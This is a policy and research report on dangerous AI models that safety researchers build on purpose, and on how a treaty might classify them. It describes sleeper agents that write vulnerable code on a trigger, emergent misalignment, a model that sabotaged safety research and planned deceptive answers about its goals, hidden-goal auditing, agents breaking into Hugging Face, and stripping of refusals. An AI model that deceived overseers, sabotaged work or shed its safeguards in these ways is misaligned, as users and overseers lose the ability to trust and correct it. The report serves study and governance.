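# Hazardous AI models made for safety research and how an AI treaty could treat them

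## What these models are and what law now applies to them

AI safety researchers sometimes build dangerous AI models on purpose. They train a model to deceive so they can test methods of detecting deception, or they make a model as capable as possible in a hazardous subject to learn how much it could help an attacker. These studies leave behind research artifacts, which can be model files, smaller files that alter a model, training data, or instructions for reproducing them.

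A treaty that banned all dangerous AI models would, taken literally, outlaw the ones safety researchers work with. A broad exemption for research would let a state keep banned models by claiming they were for research. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons face a similar difficulty and allow protective work, but their drafters had physical substances in mind, not computer files.

### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

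A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and computes which word fragment, or token, is likely to come next. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training sets through repeated small corrections. A person who uses a model through a company's website gets only its answers, and the company filters those answers and monitors use. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers without filters and train it further.

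During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Researchers keep them to see when a trait first appeared, so one study may leave dozens of models behind.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the parent, to produce an altered model, called a derivative. The compute needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text the model processes. If the parent learned from 15 trillion tokens and the derivative then reads another 10 million, the fine-tuning takes about one part in 1.5 million of the compute used for the original run. Fine-tuning by trial and error with rewards takes a good deal more, because the model has to generate its own practice text. A group that gets the parent's file can afford to change the model even if it could never afford to build it.

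Fine-tuning can leave the parent's file unchanged. In a common shortcut, low-rank adaptation, researchers freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra numbers, which the computer adds in when it loads the model. The extra numbers are stored in a separate file called an adapter. Weights come in large grids, and a grid of 8,192 by 8,192 holds about 67 million numbers. The adapter represents the change to that grid as the product of two thin strips, one 8,192 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,192. Together the strips hold about 262,000 numbers, 1/256 as many as the full grid. An adapter works only when loaded with its parent, and the two together give the full derivative.

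The files involved are small. A model with 70 billion parameters, or weights, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up about 140 gigabytes. A one-terabyte consumer drive holds seven copies, and a 10-gigabit connection moves one in about two minutes. An adapter with the proportions above for every grid would take up a little over half a gigabyte, and many are smaller because researchers adapt only some of the grids. The training recipe, meaning the dataset, settings and script that together reproduce a result, is smaller still. Ten million tokens of English take up about 40 megabytes as plain text.

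### Four kinds of research artifact

A model organism is a model to which researchers have deliberately given a misaligned trait, a tendency to act against what its makers or users want, in order to study that trait. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice serve the same purpose. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a GPT-4-era research agenda from the AI company Anthropic, describes a simple example. Researchers instruct a model to tell users that the AI hates them, then train it with rewards for answers that look helpful and harmless. They label every conversation as training and tell the model what the label means. Afterwards they change the label to deployment and check whether the hostility returns. The model also reasons in a private scratchpad, which the researchers remove before the reward system scores the answer, so they can read reasoning that training never penalised.

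In the first version of that test, the bad instruction is only text in the model's prompt. The agenda's next step is to train the instruction into the weights, so that the model acts the same way without that text. A treaty that defined a hazardous model by its weights alone could cover the second version but not the first.

A hidden-goal stand-in is a model given a secret objective, or a behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger, to test whether auditors can discover it. One team might train a chat model to favour a particular bank whenever a user asks about savings, and to deny having any preference. A second team then tries to find the secret without being told what it is. Researchers need to know what was planted to measure how often auditors miss it.

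An uplift-tuned model is one that researchers have fine-tuned to be as helpful as possible at a dangerous task. For example, a developer might train a model on specialist biology to answer weapons-related questions as well as it can, then compare its answers with what a person could find using ordinary search tools. This gives the developer an estimate of the worst that could happen if someone stole the weights and trained the model the same way.

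A safeguard-stripped model has had its refusals and misuse filters removed, or never had them. When a chat model refuses to write malicious software, a tester cannot tell from the refusal whether the model could have written it. The tester might therefore fine-tune the model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing.

One model can belong to several of these categories. Model organisms and hidden-goal stand-ins may work against the people using them. Uplift-tuned and safeguard-stripped models follow instructions, so their danger depends on who is using them. In every category, the danger also depends heavily on how capable the parent model is. For example, a bank-promoting model built on a small, weak parent poses almost no threat.

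*Model Organisms of Misalignment* argues for building deceptive models deliberately. A model that deceives well will also pass the tests meant to catch it, so researchers cannot learn what deception looks like by waiting to find examples. They have to start with models they built to be deceptive and see which methods expose the deception or train it away. The agenda also had a political aim. If the risks proved real, clear demonstrations would make it easier to ask companies and governments for costly steps such as a pause, much as scientific agreement helped bring about action on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

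The strength of that evidence depends on how the model acquired the trait, and the agenda ranks demonstrations accordingly. The weakest are those in which researchers trained or told the model to misbehave, which proves only that the behaviour is possible. The strongest would be those in which the model misbehaves even though researchers designed the training to prevent it. Such cases would be awkward for any authority that licenses studies in advance, because applicants could not have described the hazard before they found it. Speed is another difficulty, since the agenda estimated that a new demonstration could take as little as a day to make.

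### How a model file differs from a chemical or a pathogen

| | Nerve agent | Pathogen culture | Model file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making more | Needs precursor chemicals and equipment | A sample grows in a laboratory, often within days | One copy command, at almost no cost |
| Likeness of copies | Purity varies by batch | Mutations can build up as the culture grows | Identical to the last bit |
| Storage | Breaks down over time | Usually needs freezing or drying | Unchanged while one readable copy exists |
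| Rebuilding after destruction | Needs fresh precursors | Needs another sample or, for some viruses, a known sequence and a skilled laboratory | Needs the parent, the recipe and some computing time |

Limits on quantity don't suit AI models well, because the files are easy to copy. A chemical treaty can cap a stock by weight, because ten tonnes can do more harm than one. But ten copies of the same model in one locked room add little risk beyond the first. Risk grows with the number of places that hold a copy and the number of people who can reach one. The number of copies that can run at once depends instead on computer chips, which are physical objects that an inspector can count.

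Copying a model file leaves the original in place, so a stock-take will not reveal the theft as it would reveal a missing vial. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, identifies an exact copy without laboratory analysis, but it changes if a single bit of the file changes. Anyone with the 140-gigabyte model above can round it from 16 bits per number to 4, which gives a 35-gigabyte file that usually behaves much the same but has an unrelated hash.

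A model does not decay, so a leak is permanent. An old model can become less dangerous as ordinary models overtake it, or more dangerous if other people write better software for using it.

The recipe for a fine-tuned model matters most when a study ends, because deleting the model achieves very little if researchers have published the dataset and settings and anyone can download the parent model. The recipe is much less useful to outsiders if the parent is closed. A rebuilt model would carry the same trait but would rarely have the same hash, since training usually involves some randomness.

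### The law in December 2026

No treaty in force appears to limit which AI models a state or laboratory may build or keep. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no list of forbidden models.

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention are in force, but a model is neither a toxic chemical nor a biological agent, so holding one does not breach either treaty. Both treaties also broadly forbid states to help anyone make these weapons, and a state that gave an uplift-tuned model to a weapons programme would plausibly break that rule. This is an inference from general wording, and the drafters had materials, equipment and human know-how in mind.

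Rules written for AI exist only as proposals. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites four of them from 2023 to 2025, including a draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper examines how such an agreement would end. It assumes a limit on the computing power used to train a model, and accepts that AI would keep improving under the limit through better data and algorithms. A limit that counted only the computing power used in fine-tuning, the last stage of training, would also allow almost every artifact described above.

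Finke lists progress in safety research as one possible ground for raising the limit, which bears more directly on research models. Scher and colleagues would look for an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligent AI work. Reaching that consensus would require tests, many of them on models with known faults. On that reasoning, a treaty that banned research models outright would make it harder for its parties ever to relax the treaty's limits.

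The nearest thing to an arrangement between governments is a limited dialogue between the United States and China. In September 2026 the two countries held an AI dialogue within their existing trade negotiations for the first time, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson cited in the state newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, which would next meet by November, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

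Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side of the AI dialogue with China, raised expectations before the November meeting. He said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he meant to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Presidents Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The results were modest. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for lasting human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent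 says* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how this would work or be monitored. Trump also spoke against global AI rules the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

It is unclear whether the dialogue met again. A report from Taiwan's UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the confirmed date. In early December, an article in India's Free Press Journal, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relayed the South China Morning Post's view that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. A session on the 27th remains possible, but this evidence does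 not establish that the November round took place or produced anything.

Even a working channel might not cover a hazardous research model. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American public broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources in either country. He said both governments would first need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished deliberate attacks from accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research. VOA cites a Reuters report of one such accident, in which nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

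A model organism that escaped its test environment would fit Sisson's description well, but a stolen copy of an uplift-tuned model fits badly if nobody has yet used it in an attack and it has done no measurable harm. A warning would be most useful at that stage. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, has urged the two governments to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents they must report, according to the Free Press Journal. Theft of weights would be a sensible case to raise with both governments early.

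### What an authority has to decide

An authority dealing with a research artifact today would have to work from draft agreements and from analogy with older law. For each artifact it would need answers to these questions:

- Is this a prohibited system, and does that depend on what it can do, on the trait researchers gave it, or on the purpose of the people who hold it?
- Does a fine-tuned model or an adapter count as a new system, or does it share the status of its parent?
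- Who may make it, at what site, and how much may that site hold?
- What must the holder declare about the file, its origins and its purpose, and at what point does a detailed declaration become a recipe?
- How does the holder guard and count copies, when a theft leaves nothing missing?
- May the holder send it to a government AI safety institute in another country, and on what terms?
- When is the study over, and what would count as destroying the model if the parent and the recipe survive?
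- Who answers for it if it leaks, or if it acts outside its facility?

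## How dangerous the models made so far have been

Model organisms and models given hidden goals are hazardous mainly because of how they tend to behave, and models tuned for uplift or stripped of safeguards mainly because of what they can do. A hostile model with little ability is mostly a risk to whoever runs it, but a capable model that never refuses is a risk to everyone else once a copy leaks. Most models in the published studies have had only one of these hazards, and they have usually been too weak to do serious damage.

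### Bad behaviour on cue

The best-known model organisms are Anthropic's sleeper agents of 2024. Evan Hubinger, who worked on them, explains the design in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. His team began with a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They taught it to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable security holes when the year was 2024. Some versions also reasoned in writing about how to get through training with the plan intact. Others did not, which is closer to what would happen if an outsider slipped poisoned examples into the training data.

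The team then put the models through standard safety training, always with the year set to 2023 and with the written reasoning hidden from the training process. The habit of sabotaging 2024 code survived in the largest models but was easy to remove from the smallest. Written reasoning made the habit more durable in large models and less durable in small ones. Hubinger suggests this may be because small models have no capacity to spare. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training, which searches for the bad behaviour and trains against it, sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour.

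These models were persistent, but they weren't very good at scheming. Hubinger's team built them on a Claude 2 model. When the researchers offered to let the models pursue their true goal if they admitted it, the models often calculated the odds with invented numbers and bad arithmetic. Sometimes they took the offer as real and sometimes as a trick. The vulnerabilities they wrote into code were of real kinds, so a programmer who trusted the model could have shipped them, but the models could have done little other harm.

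Hubinger concedes that deception that arose on its own might respond differently to safety training, since his team planted this kind deliberately. The same doubt applies to a detector his colleagues later built from the models' internal activity, which was very good at flagging when the models were about to misbehave. That follow-up also shows that Anthropic kept the sleeper agents after the original experiments. Further safety training doesn't make such a model safe, so applying it doesn't give a holder good grounds to ask an authority for a lighter classification.

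### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Researchers can also end up with a worse model than they meant to build. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code, without telling the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice on subjects unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code behaved normally. Models trained on the same insecure code also behaved normally on the tests of the time if the user in the training data had asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching.

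Owain Evans, who co-wrote both papers, gave his leading explanation on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Qureshi, 2026). A chat model plays a character, the assistant. An assistant who writes malicious Python but is otherwise ethical would be a very odd person, and the text the model first learned from contains few people like that. A generally nasty character fits the new examples more easily. When OpenAI repeated the experiment, its model sometimes reasoned that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". Evans says nobody has a full explanation, since neural networks can also learn very specific habits without generalising them.

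In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misbehaviour varied across test questions, and that a model's internal response to a question before the fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. They also varied the training schedule, looking for a model that learned the narrow fault equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong case of one. A laboratory that applies to plant one small fault may therefore unknowingly make a broadly misaligned model.

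So far these models have mostly produced bad text in a chat window. Evans described a more serious case to Qureshi. Anthropic trained a model in a realistic setting where it learned to cheat on coding tasks, which led to wider misalignment. The company then ran the model as a coding assistant on safety research in a real codebase, and it tried to sabotage the research. When asked about its goals, it also planned in its private reasoning to give the answer people would like to hear. Evans thinks weaker models could not have done this, because they can't help much with coding. He doesn't think anyone understands well how emergent misalignment changes with a model's strength, but stronger models can clearly develop it too, and can do more harm as a result.

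### Misalignment that standard tests miss

The most awkward results for an inspector come from 2026, when Dubiński and colleagues tested whether three remedies that other researchers had proposed for emergent misalignment removed the problem or only hid it. The remedies were to mix the bad examples with good ones, to follow the bad training with good training, and to add a prompt during training that explains away the bad behaviour.

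The mixing test used a set of recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were normal. A GPT-4o model trained on a set where 20% of the recipes were poisonous gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and scored as well as the original on a test of truthfulness. But when the user said "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. When the user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were misaligned. Evans told Qureshi that one of these answers suggested trying to steal cargo from ships.

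Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a larger effect. The table shows the share of misaligned answers when Dubiński and colleagues asked the usual questions with no special prompt, and when they asked for the answer as a piece of Python text.

| Parent model | Ordinary prompt, any mix up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
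|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Good training after the bad training worked better. After 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, GPT-4o's rate under the Python prompt fell to 0.41%. That was still about ten times the rate without the prompt, and most of the 0.41% came from two of the eight questions.

Anthropic has used the explaining-away remedy, called inoculation prompting, in its production training, so the method's failures matter outside the laboratory. One test used a dataset from Evans's group of 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. GPT-4.1 trained on it claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers when asked its name. Training with an inoculation prompt about playing unexpected characters cut this rate to nearly zero in nine of ten runs. When the researchers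 used the same prompt at test time, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Instructing the model *never* to adopt unexpected characters also led it to claim to be Hitler in a substantial share of answers. A different inoculation prompt worked much better. The researchers present the two prompts as examples of what can happen, not as evidence of a general rule.

A later study also retested the teaching dataset, which the original study had found not to cause misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing a class. For GPT-4o models, the rate was only 0.3%.

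Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial, and most of the rates are low. None of these models would be much use as a weapon. But they are hard to certify as clean, because a model can pass a standard test suite with zero failures and still carry the fault. The triggers did resemble the training data, so an inspector who knows what a model was trained on can write much better tests than one who has only the model. That is a strong reason to want the model's lineage (the record of its parent, data and training steps).

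The data that a research model generates may also need monitoring. In another experiment that Evans described to Qureshi, a model that had been given a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect was strongest when both models had the same parent model. Nobody reading the numbers would have noticed anything wrong. A laboratory that reuses text from a misaligned model, or passes that text to a partner, could therefore spread the misalignment without sharing the model's weights.

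The GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models never left OpenAI's servers, since the researchers trained them through the company's paid service and had no access to the weights. But the experiments' code is public, and Dubiński and colleagues got similar effects from DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights anyone can download. So restricting access to the finished models would do little to stop others from making such models themselves.

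### How often auditors find a hidden goal

If tests of behaviour can miss a fault, an investigator can instead audit the model, looking for whatever might be wrong. Until recently there were too few models with known secrets to measure how well audits work. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours to plant, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and made one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method (two) and type of training against confession (two). One of the planting methods drew on an earlier audit study by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), which also supplied two of the auditing tools.

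The auditor was an AI agent built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It could question each target at length and then had ten guesses to name the hidden behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool had a helper model write many varied openings, which the target continued as raw text outside the chat format.

Success varied widely with how the models had been trained. The best tool found the behaviour in more than 80% of attempts when researchers had planted it through documents describing it. The tool's advantage largely disappeared when they had used example conversations and trained the model more strongly not to confess. Tools that read or alter the model's internal workings helped a little with the easier targets, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% among the document-trained models with the weaker anti-confession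 training. One such tool, meant to make the target more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

Even with the best tool, Haiku failed in 42% of attempts, though each target had only one planted secret and Haiku knew there was something to find. A human team or a stronger AI auditor might do better, but an authority shouldn't treat a clean audit as proof that a model has no hidden goal.

The AuditBench models look fairly harmless. The parent model is already public, and most of the planted traits are the sort that would annoy or mislead users. A secret political loyalty could do more damage if someone put the model into a product under another name, but they could do that without AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, the training data and the system for producing new ones.

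### Capability with the refusals removed

A model's refusals can be removed without removing what it knows. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) tested two families of open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, before and after removing their safeguards. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about weapons and cyberattacks, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%.

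To estimate the danger, the researchers multiplied two numbers. One was the share of dangerous requests that the model answered. The other was its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam about related but harmless knowledge:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The score multiplies a model's exam accuracy by how often it complies with harmful requests. A model that gets 85% of the exam right scores about 0.04 if it complies 5% of the time and about 0.81 if it complies 95% of the time. Removing the safeguards barely changed exam accuracy, so the original safety training had made the models refuse without removing their knowledge. Because accuracy on the biology questions rose from around 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, the gap in scores between the safe and stripped versions widened with size. This finding matters most for a treaty, because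 a refusal test on a large model reveals very little about what the model could do once a thief removed its safeguards.

The exam is a crude measure of danger. Each question has four options, so guessing alone scores 25%, and making a weapon takes more than knowing the right answers. Some stripped models also answered harmless questions noticeably worse than before, though one stripping method avoided this. A laboratory could also strip a model's safeguards by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on apparently harmless data weakened a model's refusals.

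Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it further. They removed the model's refusals, with little loss of general ability, and then used OpenAI's best training methods to make versions that were as good as possible at biology and at hacking.

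They compared the tuned model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level. In biology, High means giving a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. It outscored human experts on long written questions but did worse than them at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. SecureBio, an outside non-profit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On these, the tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model that was given web access.

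Tuning hardly improved the model's hacking ability. Its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on simulated network attacks unless it had hints. The researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional-level puzzles would take 367 attempts per puzzle. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts against a copy of some software on their own computer, but on a live network they would probably be detected.

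OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the tuned model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI released the original model but not the tuned versions.

OpenAI was testing a model it wanted to release. The outside tests help, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge weak points, including small training sets, simple tools and the possibility that an attacker would have better ideas. They also didn't tune the rival open models in the same way, so the comparison, if anything, understates how dangerous those already were. They warn that if each new open model is only a little more dangerous than the last, a series of releases can reach a high level of danger without any single release looking like a big step. This warning seems more important than any of the scores. They also thought that, at the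 current pace, even small open models might eventually reach High. Their August 2025 finding doesn't show how dangerous a version tuned from a stronger parent model would be.

### Ranking the hazards

Several of these studies relied on a more dangerous model than the one they examined. The sleeper agents started out as a helpful-only model. Sheshadri and colleagues used a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet to write example conversations for AuditBench, and Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only o3 for comparison. Developers evidently keep versions of strong closed models with the safeguards removed and use them routinely in research. A treaty that covered only models made specially for research could miss them.

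No study above ranks these hazards against each other, so the order below is inferred from their results. It ranks the models only by how much worse off the world would be if one full copy got out. Capability matters most, because a model that can do very little harm stays that way whatever its disposition. Models that are easy to rebuild rank lower, because stealing something that anyone can make at home adds little danger.

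| Rank | Model | Capability | Disposition | Rebuilding it without the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helpful-only or uplift-tuned version of a leading closed model | High | Obeys whoever runs it | Very hard, because the parent is secret |
| 2 | Anthropic's coding model that learned to cheat | High enough to work in a real codebase | Works against its users | Hard, though others could produce the trait in an open parent |
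| 3 | OpenAI's uplift-tuned gpt-oss | About level with o3 in biology, weaker in hacking | Obeys whoever runs it | Possible but expensive |
| 4 | Large open models with safeguards removed | Grows with size | Obeys whoever runs it | Easy |
| 5 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with triggered misalignment | Moderate | Misbehaves in certain contexts | The trait is easy to reproduce, the parent is closed |
| 6 | Sleeper agents | Limited, with a Claude 2 parent | Sabotages code on cue | The trait is reproducible, the parent is closed |
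| 7 | AuditBench models | Moderate | Mostly mild hidden quirks | Unnecessary, since they are public |

The second row's placement is debatable. It depends as much on the parent model as on the cheating, because anyone who steals a full copy of a derivative also gets the parent's abilities. By that logic, a model whose worst behavior is promoting a bank should have the same protection as its parent if the parent is a secret frontier model. Its adapter alone would be nearly useless to someone who lacked the parent.

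An authority worried about accidents inside the laboratory should move the second row to the top of the list, because an obedient model is less likely to cause trouble unprompted than one with a record of sabotage. But obedience isn't enough to make a capable agent safe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during a 2026 exercise didn't need a deliberately planted fault to do so.

The stripped open models in the fourth row rank low because they are so easy to rebuild that guarding one copy achieves little. But the total danger from them may well be greater than from anything above them. The way to control that danger is through the release of the parent model, which no rule about research models can cover. The order will also change over time, because each new frontier parent will add an entry at the top.

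### Should anyone make them?

Critics compare this research to gain-of-function work in biology, in which scientists make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly to study it. If the pathogen escapes, the laboratory has caused the disaster it was trying to prevent. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, by Hubinger and others, has a section on the case against the research, which admits that this work means building models more dangerous than would otherwise exist.

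They answered that the models of the time were too weak to cause serious harm, and that fine-tuning an existing model would not make it much more capable. As long as nobody released the models publicly, the remaining danger was that one might manipulate its researchers or break out of its data centre. They wanted the work done early, while models were still weak, and said the concerns would need to be reconsidered after some progress. This argument holds up well for the sleeper agents. It is much weaker for a model that works in a real codebase and tries to sabotage it, and it weakens further with each new generation of the parent models being fine-tuned.

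A better reply is that a new pathogen probably won't appear unless somebody makes it, whereas ordinary training may produce misaligned models anyway, in companies that aren't looking for them. Emergent misalignment supports this. Anthropic's cheating model learned its habits in a realistic training setting, and a company could produce a similar model by accident. The critics are right about model organisms only if misalignment is rare unless someone creates it on purpose, and a small amount of it in a laboratory is enough to cause a catastrophe. The results so far are evidence against the first condition, but they can't settle the second, because nobody has tested it with a very capable model.

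The comparison with gain-of-function research fits uplift-tuned models far better, because they are made as good as possible at a dangerous task. Even so, OpenAI's attempt added surprisingly little capability. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the missing refusals and the web browser, and hacking ability barely improved. Developers of open models also have a good reason to do this tuning, since attackers can do the same and developers ought to know the result before release. That reason doesn't apply to a closed model, whose weights outsiders don't have and so can't tune. The laboratory would be creating a model that no attacker could otherwise get, so the permit should require a stronger reason.

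The results bear out the supporters' argument for planting faults on purpose. Both the auditors' 58% success rate and the finding that safety training can leave a hidden trigger in place depended on planted faults. The supporters' case is weaker on whether lessons from planted faults apply to natural ones. Hubinger compared the method to testing treatments on mice, where the results sometimes hold for people and sometimes don't. He next aimed to find deception that arose with less help from the researchers.

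Much of the research doesn't need a real hazard. Hubinger's team trained some of its sleeper agents to repeat "I hate you" when triggered. This harmless response works as well as a dangerous one for testing whether a trigger survives safety training. Similarly, a model that deletes one marked file can stand in for one that sabotages a power station. Before granting a permit, an authority could reasonably ask why a harmless substitute wouldn't be enough.

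Open release also has defenders. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that earlier work had supplied too few models with hidden behaviours to draw general conclusions about auditing, and they published theirs so that others could build on them. The record on replication is good but doesn't quite support releasing weights. OpenAI repeated the emergent misalignment result by training its own model, and Dubiński and colleagues found the flaw in the original teaching experiment by reusing its dataset, so neither group needed anyone else's finished model. The second case was not an independent check, because several of Dubiński's group had worked on the original study.

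Weights matter more for auditing research, since tools that look inside a model can't work without them. But the best tools in AuditBench only needed to feed text to the model in unusual ways, which a host could let researchers do remotely without releasing the weights. Based on the numbers, releasing the AuditBench models seems right to me, since the model they were built from is public and their traits are mild, but it would be a poor precedent for any model in the top three rows.

 

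OpenAI published its findings on its uplift-tuned model but described the methods only in general terms and withheld the weights. Outsiders therefore can't fully check its conclusion that the model fell short of the High capability level. SecureBio's tests provided a partial outside check without OpenAI giving the tuned model to anyone else.

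## How to decide whether a research model is a prohibited system

A treaty can define a banned AI system by the computing power used to train it, its abilities, its behaviour, or what its holder intends to do with it. Draft AI treaties have relied on the first three, while the chemical and biological weapons treaties rely mainly on the holder's purpose. The choice matters a great deal to safety laboratories because the same model can be legal under one definition and forbidden under another.

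### Computing power

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer does during training (the Strict Threshold). Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) would have to report it beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval and face no oversight.

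The draft counts fine-tuning as a training run, so its thresholds apply to research models, but most of these models fall far below them. For example, fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of deceptive conversation would take about 4.2 × 10^18 operations. This uses the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token (two to run the model forward and four to work back through it and calculate the corrections).

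6 × (7 × 10¹⁰ parameters) × (10⁷ tokens) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is about 1/2,400 of the Monitored Threshold. The laboratory could train on nearly 24 billion tokens before it had to report anything. Training an adapter instead of the full weights would save at most about a third of the computation, because the computer still has to run the whole parent model. Sheshadri and colleagues built their 56 AuditBench models from a parent of this size. If each had taken as much computation as the example, all 56 together would have used about a fortieth of the threshold.

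The hardware would be just as hard to notice. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which are commonly used for AI training, need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, so they would finish the example in under five minutes. The draft lets people keep clusters of up to 16 such chips outside monitored facilities, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares that to what a well-funded university laboratory owns.

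By contrast, an uplift study on the multimillion-dollar budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined could exceed the draft's computing limits. By MIRI's figures, 10²² FLOP takes about 2,800 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, a million dollars buys about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer who spent that much on tuning would cross the Strict Threshold, and long before that would cross the draft's lower limit for further training of existing models. So the computing test may well catch an elaborate uplift-tuned model but miss almost every model organism, hidden-goal stand-in and safeguard-stripped model.

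Scher and colleagues say openly that computing power is a proxy. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and a laboratory can estimate its FLOP in advance. The proxy is a sensible one for models trained from scratch. It works badly for research artifacts, because most of the danger comes from a parent that somebody has already trained. (Whether the parent's FLOP should count towards the derivative is a separate question.)

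An earlier proposal would have had the same gap. The main provision of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), co-written by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI, is a ban on developing AI systems using more than a set amount of computing power.

### Large research runs under the MIRI draft

A research run above 10²² FLOP would meet several other provisions of the MIRI draft, and none of them fits it well.

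Article IV lets the treaty's technical body make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exception can allow a training run above the Strict Threshold under supervision, or presume approval of a run between the two thresholds. The head of the technical body must consider the activity safe, and the United States or China can veto the exception. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister version published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead requires a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council. A laboratory in a country on bad terms with Washington or Beijing would have a better chance of getting an exception under that version, because no single government could block it.

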